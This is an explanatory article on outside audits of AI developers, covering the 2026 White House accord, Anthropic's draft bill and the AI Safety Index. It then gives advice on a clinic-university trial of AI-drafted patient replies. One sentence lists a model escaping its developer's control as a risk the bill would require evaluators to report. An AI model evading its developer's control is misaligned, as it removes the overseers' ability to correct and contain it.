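The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary, 308-word agreement. It calls for advanced AI developers to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own work, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that the accord was no substitute for binding law. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A law Illinois passed in July goes further,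 requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and would have to report any imminent risk on the bill's list, such as a model escaping its developer's control, within 72 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that a developer could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not affect their independence. That condition would be hard to check. The bill, an early private draft, would override some state laws on outside evaluation.

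Companies' arrangements for outside review vary. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine developers, found that some safety frameworks lacked genuinely independent audits. It credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits and advised Google DeepMind to set up an independent audit. The experts worked from public material and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, so a company that disclosed little could have looked worse than it was.

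Most of these audits concern severe risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. If a developer passes one, a hospital that buys its model still doesn't know whether the model gives safe advice about blood thinners.

### An agreement for a clinic and a university

If a clinic asks a university to run its trial of AI-drafted replies, the two should register the main outcome, the comparison and the number of patients before the trial starts. They should also set a publication date for each part, so that neither side can publish the favorable results first.

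A third party, such as the university hospital's data service, can hold the trial data. The clinic sends it the messages and outcomes, and the service replaces names with codes before the researchers see the data. It also withholds the list of which patients received AI drafts until the expert reviewers have saved their verdicts. This protects the patients, the clinic and the result, because the researchers never hold an identifiable record and the clinic cannot quietly remove an awkward case.

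The researchers need the right to publish whatever they find. The clinic can have 30 days before publication to check the paper for information that identifies patients and correct factual errors. It may attach a reply, but it can't forbid publication or extend the deadline. If the paper describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit, the researchers can withhold the details for the usual 90 days while the supplier fixes it.

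Before any doctor writes a test case or grades a draft, the clinic should say in writing who is paying, who will own the cases, who can see the answers, and whether the model's supplier may train on them. A verbal promise is hard to enforce after the staff who made it have left.

The agreement should name one person, probably the medical director, who must respond to the findings. If the researchers find that drafts leave out urgent advice, she decides the same day whether to switch the tool off for those messages. For less serious findings, she has two weeks to explain in writing what the clinic will change, who will do it and when, or why it will change nothing. The researchers can publish her answer with their paper.

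The supplier may replace the model halfway through a study, so the clinic should ask for notice of any change. It should also ask for written permission to test the system and publish the results, and it should save the model's version, its instructions and every draft. If the model changes, the researchers can analyse the periods before and after separately. They should give the clinic their safety findings within weeks instead of waiting for a journal. By the time the paper appears, the clinic will probably be using a different model, but it can run the saved messages through the new one and have the same doctors grade the replies.
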